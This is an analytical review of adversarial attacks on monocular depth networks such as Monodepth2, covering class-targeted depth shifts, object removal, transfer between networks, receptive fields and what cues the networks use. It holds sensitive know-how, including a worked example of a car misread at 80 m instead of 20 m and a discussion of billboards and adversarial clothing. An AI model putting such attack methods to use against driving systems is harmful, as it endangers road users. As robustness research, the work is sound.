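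Like the class errors of Wong and colleagues, the mean depth inside the mask doesn't measure changes in the rest of the scene. It would have been the same if the attack had pushed the entire street out to 80 m along with the car. Zhang and colleagues say that the rest of the depth map barely changed, and their evidence is the same example image, in which a pole near the car kept its shape. So the study shows that an object's predicted depth can move a long way, on average over thousands of images, but not how selectively it moves.

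The 10 per cent and fourfold shifts conflict less than they seem to. Wong and colleagues tried to scale the depth of a class by at most 10 per cent, and in their removal examples, some objects took on the much greater depth of the background even with small perturbation bounds. The two groups also attacked different networks with different perturbation limits. Neither group tested intermediate shifts, such as moving all cars 50 per cent farther away, which would show at what point a tightly bounded perturbation starts to fail for a class, as it does for a whole scene.

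### Twenty metres read as eighty

A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) would reach a stationary vehicle 20 m ahead in 1.3 seconds. If the depth model predicted that the vehicle was 80 m away, the estimated time to reach it would be 5.3 seconds.

With firm braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 16 m to stop from that speed. That leaves 4 m, or about a quarter of a second, before braking must begin. A controller that relied on the false distance would calculate that it could wait another 4.3 seconds, but the collision would happen about three seconds before then.

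A 10 per cent shift that makes 20 m read as 22 m adds 0.13 seconds to the estimated time of arrival. The partial shift achieved for pedestrians adds about 0.05 seconds. Errors of this size could matter in borderline cases, but they are no larger than the network's usual errors.

The calculation assumes that the controller uses only this depth estimate and that the error persists. To sustain the error, the attacker would have to supply a new perturbation for each frame during the approach, since an unperturbed frame could correct it.

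### The time needed to compute an attack

Wong and colleagues needed 12 seconds per image, about 11 of which they spent running Monodepth2 500 times at 22 milliseconds a run. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers 180 m in 12 seconds, so the image is out of date by the time the attacker has computed the perturbation for it. Wong and colleagues concluded that "we are safe for now" because the attacks do not transfer and cannot be computed in real time.

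The speed part of that argument was always the weaker part, because computing time depends on the hardware and the number of steps, and both can change. Zhang and colleagues used only 20 steps, which would take under half a second at Monodepth2's speed. That is still too slow for live video but far less than 12 seconds. However, they attacked other networks with a looser bound, so 20 steps may not give the fine control that Wong and colleagues obtained with 500.

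An attacker can apply a universal perturbation to any image without computing a new one. Zhang and colleagues built such patterns for their networks, and the most effective one raised ResNet-18's average error over the whole depth map from 4.2 m to 9.4 m. A universal pattern that changed only the predicted depth of vehicles would be more worrying, but neither study attempted one.

### Perturbations on networks they were not made for

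Wong and colleagues' black-box attacker depends on perturbations transferring from one network to another, but they tested transfer only for whole-scene scaling. They tested it between each pair of three networks: Monodepth2, its predecessor Monodepth, and PackNet. The two Monodepth networks have similar designs and training, while PackNet uses three-dimensional convolutions and was trained with a different loss. The perturbations generally failed on networks other than the one they were computed for. Between the two Monodepth networks, transfer even declined as the bound on perturbation size grew, perhaps because larger perturbations are more closely fitted to the original network.

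The last column of the table above gives the corresponding results for single objects. Zhang and colleagues got one notable transfer, from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, where the mean depth rose by 15 m, a quarter of the rise achieved with direct access. In the other eleven pairings, the best perturbation added only about 2 to 7 m. The two studies look further apart than they are because Wong and colleagues define success as reaching a chosen target depth, whereas Zhang and colleagues count any increase in the object's depth. A perturbation that moves a car from 21 m to 27 m when the target was 100 m misses the target, but the 6 m error is not negligible.

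Mathew, Patra and Mathew (2020), in *Monocular Depth Estimators*, found a similar pattern in a broader set of six self-supervised networks. Their attack computes one universal perturbation per network, designed to degrade the depth map by disrupting the network's internal features. It is untargeted and not class-specific. At a medium strength, each perturbation raised its own network's error by 25 to 101 per cent and the other networks' errors by 2 to 18 per cent. Monodepth2's error doubled under its own perturbation. Of the five perturbations made for other networks, the one for Monodepth affected Monodepth2 least, raising its error by 7 per cent.

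Attacking several networks at once worked much better. When Wong and colleagues optimised a single perturbation for Monodepth and Monodepth2 together, it fooled each network as effectively as a perturbation made for that network alone, at every bound. Adding two separately computed perturbations together also worked at the smallest bound, but less well as the bound grew. They suggest that optimising for many likely models could eventually produce perturbations that transfer to any network.

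That remains a conjecture. The joint perturbation succeeded against two networks, but it was optimised using the gradients of both, so it is a white-box attack on both. Showing transfer would require optimising on several networks and testing on another that wasn't used in the optimisation. The experiment does show that perturbations that fool both networks exist within the same bounds, so the failure to transfer between them isn't due to any incompatibility in what fools them. An attack optimised on only one network isn't steered towards those perturbations.

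### Objections at peer review

The four reviewers of Wong and colleagues' paper largely accepted the measurements but disagreed about their significance. One doubted that results on Monodepth2 applied to monocular depth networks in general and thought the comparison with Monodepth was too brief to settle the question. Wong and colleagues replied that they had never claimed the weaknesses were universal, and pointed to their tests with PackNet and their experiments on VNL, a supervised network for indoor scenes. This satisfied the reviewer, who raised the rating to accept. But the indoor experiments covered only 20 images and only scaled or flipped whole scenes, so the evidence on classes and single objects still comes from Monodepth2.

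Another reviewer questioned the purpose of the attack, because each perturbation works on only one image and a patch that could be stuck on a real object would be more practical. The reply was that the same method can produce patches if the attacker confines the perturbation to a chosen region, and that the limit on pixel changes keeps the perturbation invisible. This is mathematically true, but a pattern limited to five brightness steps is poorly suited to printing, because the camera and lighting would change it by more than that. After the reply, the reviewer moved towards acceptance but still asked why anyone would need to perturb a single frame.

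A third thought the main result unsurprising, because researchers already expected any deep network to be vulnerable to white-box attacks. This objection is strongest against whole-scene scaling and weaker against the differences between classes, which nobody could have predicted from that general vulnerability.

The most favourable reviewer feared that the press would find the paper alarming and wanted it to state more clearly that the attack was impractical, while the conference's programme chairs asked for a fuller discussion of possible harm. In the published statement, Wong and colleagues wrote that the perturbations "cannot cause harm outside of the academic setting", citing the computing time and the lack of transfer. That claim is too strong, because the experiments show only that these two obstacles existed in 2020 for a small number of networks. The paper's joint optimisation is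 also a step towards overcoming one of them.

### Newer depth models

The networks in these studies are old by the field's standards. Depth Anything and its successors are general-purpose depth models built on transformers and trained on far larger and more varied image collections than KITTI. As of October 2026, there appear to be no published tests of class-specific or instance-specific perturbations on any of these newer models.

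BiTAA (Zhang, Zhou and Yin, 2025) is a single perturbation, applied to the full image or a patch, that impairs object detection and biases monocular depth estimates at the same time. *Guided Diffusion-based Generation of Adversarial Objects for Real-World Monocular Depth Estimation Attacks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an image-generating model to design objects that mislead depth networks.

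Other studies alter the camera's view. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) examines errors caused by lens damage. *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) simulates an extra lens in front of the camera and measures the effect much as Zhang and colleagues did, by the mean depth inside the object's mask. Enlarging a vehicle's image threefold reduced its estimated depth by about 13 m on three depth networks, including Monodepth2. This is a much cruder change than a bounded perturbation because it alters the vehicle's actual size in the image.

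*Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (2025) tests robustness to ordinary changes in objects, cameras, lighting and materials in artificial scenes. No attacker chooses the most damaging change, so a model could do well on this test and still be vulnerable to a perturbation computed from its gradients.

The attack procedure can also be run on newer networks. Anyone with a model's weights can compute the gradients, define a masked target and run the same loop, so some vulnerability to white-box attack would not be surprising. It is unknown how large a perturbation would be needed, or whether the predicted depth of people would again be harder to change than that of cars. If a model predicts depth only up to an unknown scale, a 10 per cent shift of the whole scene would be meaningless, but a shift of the vehicles relative to the road would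 still be meaningful.

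## Perturbing only the object or only its surroundings

Wong and colleagues tested whether the location of the perturbation matters by removing cyclists and pedestrians from Monodepth2's depth maps under three rules. The rules differed only in which pixels the attack could change. As before, M is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere.

| Version | Limit on the object | Limit on the surroundings | Published result |
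|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | ‖M ∘ v‖∞ ≤ ξ | ‖(1 − M) ∘ v‖∞ ≤ ξ | Object gone; most of the perturbation on it, some far away |
| Object only | ‖M ∘ v‖∞ ≤ ξ | ‖(1 − M) ∘ v‖∞ = 0 | Some objects gone, others missing only their outer parts |
| Surroundings only | ‖M ∘ v‖∞ = 0 | ‖(1 − M) ∘ v‖∞ ≤ ξ | Parts of the object gone |

The last row is surprising because parts of a person disappeared from the depth map even though every pixel of that person in the image was unchanged. Wong and colleagues concluded that depth networks use global context for local predictions, so an attacker can target an object by changing other parts of the image.

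### How a distant pixel affects a depth prediction

A convolutional layer computes each of its values from a small window of the layer below, often 3 by 3. The area of the image that can affect an output value is called its receptive field, and stacking layers widens it. With three 3 by 3 layers, the receptive field is 7 pixels across. The pixels in the middle have more influence because more routes lead from them to the output. Along one dimension, the numbers of routes from the seven pixels are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1.

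*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) shows that in deep stacks, the influence of input pixels on an output unit falls off from the centre of its receptive field roughly as a Gaussian curve. Luo and colleagues call the area with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. Its radius grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to that number. For 20 layers with equal weights, the theoretical field is 41 pixels across, but the standard deviation of the influence is under 4 pixels. The proof covers simplified networks, and Luo and colleagues found that the effective field grows during training.

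Reducing the resolution inside the network widens both fields. Monodepth2's encoder, ResNet-18, halves the resolution five times, which turns a 640 by 192 image into a grid of 20 by 6 cells. Neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart in the image, so one 3 by 3 filter at this level combines features from places up to 64 pixels apart. The filter sizes and strides of a standard ResNet-18 give each cell in the last layer a theoretical field 435 pixels wide, more than the image's height and about two-thirds of its width. The decoder mixes these cells further as it restores the resolution. It also takes finer features directly from earlier layers, which gives each depth value shorter, more local paths to the image.

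The attack follows the same routes backwards. The gradient of a predicted depth D(u,v) with respect to an image value I(i,j,c) is a sum over all the routes between them, and each route contributes the product of the weights and slopes along it. Outside the theoretical receptive field there are no routes, so the gradient is exactly zero. Inside it, the gradient from a distant pixel may be tiny, but the attacker can combine many pixels. For a small bound ξ, the most that an attack can change D(u,v) is about

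ξ · Σ |∂D(u,v) / ∂I(i,j,c)|

where the sum runs over all the image values that the attacker may change.

Transformers remove the built-in effect of distance. They divide the image into small patches, and each global attention layer updates every patch's features with a weighted average over all the patches, using weights that depend on the patches' content. A change at one edge of the image can therefore affect features at the other edge within a single layer. This influence isn't guaranteed, because training may still give most of the weight to nearby patches.

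### From the pictures to "non-local context"

The argument that Wong and colleagues make can be set out in five steps:

1. An unrestricted attack changes some pixels far from the object.
2. Those distant changes help to remove the object.
3. Changing only the surroundings removes parts of the object, so its predicted depth depends on pixels elsewhere.
4. Changing only the object sometimes fails to remove all of it, so complete removal can require those other pixels.
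5. The network therefore uses non-local context to predict depth.

The pictures show changes far from the object, but these do not necessarily help remove it. The loss also penalises any change to the background's predicted depth, so some of the distant perturbation may serve to keep the depth of the road and buildings unchanged while the object disappears. Deleting the distant part of a finished perturbation would test this. The object would reappear in the depth map if that part was helping to remove it, whereas only the background depth would shift if that part was just preserving the background.

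The surroundings-only attack is better evidence, since only the perturbed surroundings can change the object's predicted depth. However, like the other removals, it is shown only in pictures, with no measurements, and one reviewer of Wong and colleagues' paper described the effect as "qualitatively shown". Running the attack on every cyclist and pedestrian in the 200 scenes, and reporting how much of each one reached the background depth, would provide those measurements.

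Another difficulty is that the surroundings include the pixels right next to the object. When Wong and colleagues rescaled whole scenes, the perturbations lay mostly along object boundaries, with concentrations on the road. An attack could therefore weaken a pedestrian's outline from the outside without using non-local context. Any error in the annotated outline would also let the attack change pixels at the pedestrian's edge. The remedy is to add a guard band, a strip around the object that the attacker may not change, and widen it step by step until the attack stops working.

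The comparison between the two restricted attacks is also unequal. At Monodepth2's resolution, a pedestrian 10 m away covers roughly 60 by 25 pixels, or 1,500, while the surroundings contain about 121,000, about 80 times as many. By the formula above, the two regions give the attacker equal power if an average surrounding pixel has about one-eightieth the influence of an average pedestrian pixel. The object-only attack's failures may therefore occur because it has too few pixels to perturb, rather than because it needs context. Useful controls would be to limit the surroundings-only attack to 1,500 pixels and to raise ξ for the object-only attack to see whether the remaining parts disappear.

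Even the shape of those remaining parts is hard to interpret, because the outer parts of the pedestrian disappeared from the depth map first. If the untouched surroundings were keeping the pedestrian there, the outer parts might be the hardest to remove, since more of their receptive field lies outside the area the attacker can change. Perhaps the network extends the neighbouring background depth inwards once the outline is weak enough, but that is a guess from very few examples.

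### Success measured against distance

A guard-band experiment exists for image segmentation but not for depth estimation. In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Nakka and Salzmann (2019) tried to make networks label vehicles and other moving objects as the nearest background by changing only static parts of the scene. They kept a minimum distance, the guard band, between the perturbation and any moving object. They used 150 Cityscapes images, at 1,024 by 512 pixels, in which vehicles filled at least 8 per cent of the frame. The table gives the share of the objects' pixels that received the false label.

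| Network | No gap | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN (plain convolutional) | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN (filters with spaced-out inputs) | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet (attention) | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet (pooling over large regions) | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet (links every position to every other) | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

The repeated 90 per cent is a ceiling, because the attack stopped once it reached that level.

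With no gap, the attack on the FCN relabels most of the target, much like the surroundings-only attack on Monodepth2. A gap of 50 pixels almost eliminates the effect, although the FCN's ResNet backbone has a theoretical receptive field hundreds of pixels wide. A network can therefore be vulnerable to perturbations outside an object even when distant pixels have hardly any usable influence. The FCN is the network in the table most similar to Monodepth2, which has no attention and no pooling over large regions. But Monodepth2 predicts depth at a lower resolution, so the FCN's figures don't apply to it directly.

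Distant perturbations can strongly affect the other networks. Attention alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a network is, since DANet at 150 pixels is less vulnerable than PSPNet, which has no attention. Access to wider context fits the results better than accuracy does. Nakka and Salzmann say that more accurate networks are more sensitive to these attacks, but their DRN was easier to attack than the FCN despite being slightly less accurate on clean images.

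Widening the gap also leaves the attacker fewer pixels to perturb. In a separate test, Nakka and Salzmann restricted the attack to the most effective 5 per cent of the static area. It still relabelled 44 per cent of the target pixels in PSANet and 21 per cent in PSPNet, compared with 1 per cent in the FCN. Perturbing a small area can be enough to relabel many target pixels, but the perturbed pixels may have been close to the objects. An experiment would need to move a patch of fixed size outwards in steps to separate the effect of distance from that of area.

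*SwitchPatch* (2025) uses a similar design, but against a stop-sign detector. As a separate trigger moved away from the sign, the attack's success rate against YOLOv5 fell from 95.5 to 51.5 per cent, and beyond 30 cm the trigger had a negligible effect. The paper suggests two causes, one in the detector (its limited receptive field) and one in the attack (too little variation in the trigger's position during optimisation).

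For depth, the nearest evidence comes from visible patches. Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks*, optimised patches to read as 3 m or 150 m away and found that the errors stayed around the patch. Their loss counted only the depth under the patch, however, so nothing in the optimisation rewarded an effect elsewhere. They also mapped how strongly a region R of the image could affect each predicted depth:

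H(u,v) = |Σ ∂D(u,v) / ∂I(i,j,c)|

Here the sum is over the pixels and colours in R. In the paper's example, the map matched the area that real patches affected. But the absolute value is taken after summing, so positive and negative gradients cancel. An attacker can avoid this by choosing the sign of the change at each pixel, so H may understate how far an attack from R could reach. Taking the absolute value of each gradient before summing would give a fairer estimate.

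Mathew and colleagues instead measured the damage over the whole depth map. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels, about 0.5 per cent of the image, raised Monodepth2's root mean square error from 4.91 m to 5.31 m. The patch area alone could account for this rise. If the measured points are spread evenly, errors of about 28 m at the patch, with no change elsewhere, would produce it. Reporting the error in rings around the patch would show whether the damage spread further. As of October 2026, no published study of an attack on monocular depth appears to do this or to vary the width of a guard band.

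### Influence under attack and reliance on ordinary images

Even if a guard-band test showed that changing the image 150 pixels away from a pedestrian could remove the pedestrian from the depth map, the network might not need those distant pixels to place pedestrians correctly in ordinary images. An attack searches for any combination of changes that works, including combinations that no street scene contains.

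*Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) reports several of the controls that are missing for depth. A 100 by 100 pixel patch was placed in the corner of 416 by 416 images, away from the objects, to stop the detector YOLOv2 from recognising one class. Average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, fell from 76.0 to 55.4 per cent. White patches and random noise in the same place caused no drop, so the damage depended on the computed pattern. On KITTI street scenes, a single patch reused across images cut average precision for cars from 59.0 to 31.8 per cent.

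Saha and colleagues then narrowed the receptive field by shrinking the filters in YOLOv2's later layers to a single pixel. A patch reused across images then had no effect, which confirms that it works through the receptive field. Accuracy on clean images also dropped by 17 percentage points. This drop may not be due only to the loss of context because, as they point out, smaller filters also reduce the network's capacity.

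Their other approach kept the filters and penalised YOLOv2 during training when features outside an object's bounding box influenced its detection. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.9 to 76.1 per cent, while the drop in accuracy caused by a newly computed patch shrank from 20.6 to 11.3 points. Almost half of the vulnerability therefore came from influence the detector didn't need. Training Monodepth2 the same way would show how much of its sensitivity to the surroundings is useful.

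Yamanaka and colleagues provide some evidence that depth networks rely on context. On a clean image, the encoder activations that contributed to the depth in a marked region covered a wide area around it. When a patch filled that region, the contributing activations were concentrated on the patch. This result comes from one example and one network, but it suggests that a network's behaviour under attack is a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour. Experiments that move or alter objects in ordinary images, such as those of van Dijk and de Croon, test more directly what a network relies on.

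### Billboards and clothing

Wong and colleagues asked whether a billboard could make a car seem to disappear. Their surroundings-only attack does not test this, because it could change every pixel of road, building and sky up to the object's outline. A billboard might fill 1 or 2 per cent of the image, usually at some distance from the car, and would have to work from many viewpoints, but it would not be limited to changes of five brightness steps. A fair test would confine the attack to a rectangle of that size and let the colours vary freely. Patterns on the road surface can be closer to the object, so they are a different case.

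Judging by the pictures, "adversarial clothing" has better prospects than a billboard, because the object-only attack removed some people completely, while the surroundings-only attack removed only parts of people. The low bound on pixel changes also matters more for clothing, since printed fabric can differ from ordinary fabric by far more than 0.02. The reviewer who took the billboard seriously nevertheless thought that the object-only results would make adversarial clothing difficult.

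Later attacks on the object itself support the same conclusion. *SSAP* (2024) describes a patch whose loss function is designed to widen the affected region, and reports a substantial effect on about 99 per cent of the target region for both a convolutional and a transformer-based depth network. Kusakabe and colleagues found their projected light pattern by testing candidates on the real scene. These results show that the limits of an almost invisible perturbation do not reliably indicate what a visible pattern can do, but neither proves that a moving person could wear such a pattern successfully, because cloth folds and turns.

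## What the attacks show about how networks represent objects

When a perturbation brings every vehicle in a depth map 10 per cent closer and leaves most of the street alone, it is tempting to conclude that the network has an internal notion of a vehicle, which the attacker has found and adjusted. That conclusion can mean any of three things:

- The network encodes object classes. Its internal features differ between a car and a hedge because one is a car, and the predicted depth depends on that difference.
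- The network treats an object as one unit with one distance. Whatever the class, the depths of its pixels are tied together and move together.
- The network groups pixels by edges and position. It fills each region between strong edges with a depth that depends mainly on where the region lies in the image, which requires no information about objects at all.

These claims predict different things about an attack:

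| Claim | Prediction | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Encodes classes | A pattern computed on some cars also moves other cars, but not other things with a similar outline | Apply the pattern to new cars and to car-shaped boxes |
| Treats an object as one unit | Moving half a car drags the other half along | Ask for a new depth on the left half only |
| Groups by edges and position | A plain shape with a car's outline and position moves as easily as a car | Attack both at the same perturbation bound |

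A successful attack on one class doesn't show whether the network represents classes, because the attacker's mask specifies which pixels belong to the class. An attacker could run the same procedure with a star-shaped mask that covered parts of a car, a wall and the sky. Wong and colleagues also made Monodepth2 output mirrored scenes and the depth maps of quite different streets, and those targets did not follow the classes in the image. A network with no information about classes could still be flexible enough to produce a target depth map altered only where the mask covers vehicles.

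The difficulty of the attack would be more informative. One could move the car's mask sideways onto a wall and attempt the same 10 per cent shift. If the car-shaped piece of wall moved just as far under the same bound on the perturbation, the car's identity would have made no difference. Wong and colleagues report no control of this kind, but another of their experiments could be adapted to test the claim about units. They took a perturbation that mirrored a scene and added it to the image at a quarter, half and three-quarters strength, and the predicted scene changed smoothly from the original to its mirror image. Doing this with a perturbation for one car, and plotting the depths of its bonnet, roof and wheels, would show whether they move together.

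### Position in the image against size

Van Dijk and de Croon studied the same question without adversarial perturbations. They tested Monodepth, the predecessor of Monodepth2, by making visible changes to images and recording how the depth map changed.

Objects, mostly cars, were cut out of KITTI images and pasted into other KITTI images where a car could plausibly stand, such as an empty lane on the left. The original size and position counted as a relative distance of 1.0, which was increased in steps of 0.1 up to 3.0. In one set of images, the car shrank and its lowest point moved towards the horizon, as happens when a real car drives away. In another, the car moved towards the horizon but kept its size. In the third, it shrank but its lowest point stayed where it was.

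When both position and size changed, the predicted distance stayed close to the correct one. When only the position changed, Monodepth's estimates still followed the correct distance, but they were slightly too high and varied more. When only the size changed, the predicted distance stayed about the same, even for a car drawn at a third of its original size with its tyres at the same height in the image.

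The position rule is

Z = f · Y / y

where Y is the height of the camera above the road and y is the number of pixels between the horizon and the ground contact point, the place where the object meets the road. With f = 720 pixels, close to the value for KITTI's full-size images, and Y = 1.65 m, the product f · Y is 1,188. A car at 20 m therefore meets the road 59 pixels below the horizon, and a car at 18 m meets it 66 pixels below. One pixel corresponds to about 34 cm at 20 m and 1.3 m at 40 m.

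The car's size in the image is a similarly strong signal. A car 1.4 m tall covers 50 pixels at 20 m and 56 pixels at 18 m. But the size rule requires a typical height for each kind of object, while the contact rule works for anything standing on a flat road. On a level road the two rules agree, because the ratio of this car's height in the image to y is 1.4/1.65, or 0.85, at every distance. A network trained on such images gains little from learning both rules, which may be why Monodepth relied on the contact rule, the simpler of the two.

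This also suggests how a small perturbation could change a car's estimated distance. For a car at 20 m to seem 10 per cent closer, its contact point with the road would have to appear about 7 pixels lower, or just over 3 pixels once the image is reduced to 192 rows for Monodepth2. A change of five brightness steps can't visibly move the edge of a tyre, but it might shift the position that the network derives from that edge. If so, an attack should be much less effective when it is barred from changing a narrow strip along the bottom of the car than when it is barred from changing an equally large strip along the roof. That experiment would connect the results from pasted cars to the attacks, but as of October 2026 it appears that no one has published it.

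Size may still affect parts of the depth map. Van Dijk and de Croon measured the distance from a flat area around the headlights or tail lights because they thought the predicted length of a car very likely depended on its size in the image. A car's front, roof and back are at different depths in the map, so "one distance" can at most mean one overall position, with those depths set relative to it.

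### When the camera tilts

The contact rule needs the position of the horizon, which moves in the image when the car brakes or hits a bump. A network could find the horizon in each image or assume that it is always in the same place, and Monodepth does something in between.

Van Dijk and de Croon first used the natural variation in KITTI, where the horizon moves by about 10 pixels either way. They took the true horizon from the laser scanner and found the predicted horizon by fitting a line to the disparities on the road and extending it to the height at which disparity reaches zero. Monodepth's predicted horizon moved 0.60 pixels for every pixel of true movement, whereas it would have moved one pixel if the network fully corrected for tilt.

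Noise in the measurement of the true horizon could have lowered that figure, so they cropped each image at seven heights, from 30 pixels above the centre to 30 pixels below it. This imitates a tilt of two to three degrees, and the size of the shift is known exactly. The slope rose to 0.71, and the correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.92. When they tilted the crops sideways, the predicted road also turned by less than the true angle.

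With a slope of 0.71, the network fails to correct for 2.9 of every 10 pixels of horizon movement. If it estimated distance from the contact rule alone, a 10-pixel movement of the horizon, or 0.8 degrees of tilt, would make it place a car at 20 m at about 19 or 21 m. Camera tilt would then cause a 5 per cent error without any attack, which equals the smaller of the two shifts that Wong and colleagues tried to produce. Van Dijk and de Croon confirmed that the predicted distances to real obstacles in KITTI change with camera pitch.

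### A fridge on the road

Van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, and both disappeared into a flat road surface in Monodepth's depth map, while a car pasted in the same way remained visible. This suggests that Monodepth needs more than a contact point with the road, since a contact point alone should work for any obstacle.

The pasted fridge may have gone undetected because it had no shadow, rather than because the network had learned object classes from KITTI, whose streets are full of cars and have no fridges. Both the fridge and the dog appeared as obstacles once Van Dijk and de Croon drew a dark shadow under them. Nearly every car in KITTI has such a shadow, which gives it a strong edge where it meets the ground. Two triangles pasted into an image also appeared as obstacles, although one was plain black and the other had only a car's texture. Their distances seemed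 to follow from their lowest points.

Removing the middle of a car hardly changed the depth map. With only its bottom and side edges left, the car still appeared almost complete, as if the network had filled in the space between them. Without the bottom edge, the two sides appeared as separate thin objects.

The fridge with a shadow is the most informative of these examples because it appeared in the depth map only up to the gap between its lower and upper doors. A network would produce this result if it filled in the object from the ground up to the next strong horizontal edge, but a network that treated the fridge as one unit would have included both doors.

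Tests on whole images also indicate that the network can estimate depth without much of the information that identifies a class. Monodepth's average relative error was 0.124 on normal images and 0.130 on greyscale ones. When every object was a single flat colour without texture, the error rose to 0.244 with the average colour for each class and to 0.192 with arbitrary bright label colours. The lower error with unrealistic colours suggests that contrast between neighbouring regions matters more than realistic colour.

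Grouping by edges and position explains most of the results for Monodepth, but the evidence is uneven. The position test covered 1,862 measurements, while the results for the fridge, the dog, the triangles and the partial cars come from single pictures. Van Dijk and de Croon also warn that they studied one network trained on one dataset. Monodepth2 has a similar design, but its encoder was first trained to classify images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so it may have retained more information about classes.

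### Which pixels are enough

Hu, Zhang and Okatani (2019), in *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, searched for the smallest part of an image from which a depth network can still produce its usual depth map. They trained a second network to look at the image I and output a mask M with values between 0 and 1. The depth network N then received the masked image, and the second network learned to minimise

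difference(N(I), N(I ∘ M)) + λ · average(M)

The first term keeps the depth map close to the original, while the second makes the mask as sparse as possible. A larger λ removes more pixels.

On indoor images, keeping 59 per cent of the pixels raised one network's error from 0.555 to 0.668, and keeping 36 per cent raised it to 0.758. Hu and colleagues describe the accuracy from sparse pixels as similar to that from the whole image, which overstates the result, since the error grew by more than a third. Still, the network recovered most of the depth map without almost two-thirds of the pixels. The choice of pixels also mattered, because keeping the strongest edges in the image gave worse results than using the learned masks.

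The masks kept some edges and dropped others, regardless of their strength. In one KITTI image they kept a guard rail and dropped the bright white line painted on the road. They also kept the area around the vanishing point, where the sides of the road converge, in nearly every KITTI image. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because distant points produce large errors in metres, so training gives them more weight, and because the vanishing point is a good guide to the geometry of the road. The vanishing point could also help a network find the horizon, which would fit Monodepth's partial correction for tilt.

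For small objects, the masks often covered the whole interior as well as the outline. Hu and colleagues conjecture that the networks recognise these objects and use their sizes to estimate distance. This is close to the opposite of what van Dijk and de Croon found when they removed the middle of a car and changed its size. However, the networks were trained differently, those of Hu and colleagues on measured depth and Monodepth on stereo pairs. The masks also depended on the training loss. Adding a term for depth gradients made them cover more of each object's surface, and adding one for surface orientation brought out small objects. The networks may therefore use interiors because the loss rewards correct surfaces, without recognising the objects.

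The method has another weakness as a test of object knowledge. The second network receives the complete image, so the shape of its mask can carry information. A pedestrian-shaped mask shows the depth network where the pedestrian is, even if the pixels inside contribute little. Removing the middle of a car by hand avoids this problem, but researchers have done this on far fewer images.

### Near at the bottom, far at the top

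Monodepth2 most strongly resisted an attack that did not target any class. Wong and colleagues tried to turn its depth map upside down, with the near road at the top and the distant scene at the bottom. Even at the largest perturbation bound, the error stayed at about 15 per cent. Failed attempts left parts of the cars and the road in the lower half of the depth map, and even successful ones produced depth maps with ripples.

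When given unperturbed images turned upside down, Monodepth2 still placed the bottom half, which now showed sky, nearer than the top half, which now showed road and cars. So the network has learned a layout for street scenes, and that layout can override the content of the image.

The order of difficulty reversed indoors. For VNL, the indoor network, flipping the depth map vertically was easier than flipping it horizontally. Wong and colleagues explain that rooms vary more in layout than roads, so the network is less likely to associate the bottom of the image with short distances.

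The 15 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because turning a street upside down requires very large changes in predicted depth. Suppose two pixels at 6 m and 60 m have to swap depths. Before the attack, their errors relative to the target depths are 0.9 and 9.0, an average of 495 per cent. An attack that ended at 15 per cent would have closed about 97 per cent of the gap. Real images contain less extreme pairs, but the starting error is still likely to be many times larger than in a 10 per cent shift. Wong and colleagues make the same argument about their indoor tests, where they attribute the difficulty of mirroring to the large difference between the original and target depths. Those tests also used a different network, training method and number of attack steps.

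The check with upside-down photographs avoids these problems because it involves no target. Its result also fits the result with pasted cars, since a rule that links height in the image to distance would produce both. However, the same kind of perturbation could move a car into the upper part of the depth map, where cars never appear in KITTI, so the layout is not completely rigid.

### Why people and signs are harder to move

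In the class-specific attacks, the predicted depth of vehicles and vegetation moved most of the way to the 10 per cent target, while that of people and traffic signs moved less than half way. People and signs in KITTI are smaller, thinner and less common than cars, and any of these differences could explain the result. It could also arise if the network encoded people as a class and somehow made their depth harder to change.

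Small area is a strong candidate because of how the attack works. Suppose people fill 1 per cent of an image and the target puts them 10 per cent closer. If the loss averages over every pixel, as the published formula does, moving them the full 10 per cent lowers it by only 0.11 percentage points. A change of 0.11 per cent in the rest of the image, about 2 cm at 20 m, cancels that gain. If vehicles fill 15 per cent of the image, the same shift lowers the loss by 1.7 points, and the background has to change by almost 2 per cent, or 40 cm at 20 m, to cancel it. The gradients for a small class are also smaller. Wong and colleagues list one learning rate for each bound, with no adjustment for class, so the 500 steps might have ended before the people had moved as far as they could.

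The image area a class covers can't explain the whole ranking. Roads and pavements fill a large part of most KITTI images, yet the paper's supplement ranks flat surfaces as harder to attack than sky and vegetation. Perhaps the learned layout constrains the depth of a road more tightly than that of a tree.

Small or thin shapes add to the problem because more of their pixels lie near an edge. At Monodepth2's resolution, the back of a car at 20 m is about 31 by 26 pixels, a pedestrian 12 by 31 and a round sign 60 cm across about 11 by 11. If each is treated as a rectangle, 26 per cent of the car's pixels lie within two pixels of the edge, compared with 42 per cent for the pedestrian and 60 per cent for the sign. Near an edge, the network has to switch between the depth of the object and that of the background, and features computed at low resolution mix the two. Small errors in the annotated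 outline also matter more for these shapes. The human class includes the bicycles people ride, which makes its outlines thinner still.

High contrast could make an object either harder or easier to attack. A small perturbation may be less able to weaken a strong edge, and traffic signs are designed to stand out. But a car has a broad dark shadow where it meets the road. If the network uses that edge to place the car, the attacker has about 30 pixels of it to work on at 20 m, whereas a pedestrian meets the road only at a pair of shoes. Brightness matters too, and many signs have white areas. Wong and colleagues noticed that their perturbations were small on white surfaces, such as a wall and the side of a truck, but large on black vehicles. They did not explain the difference.

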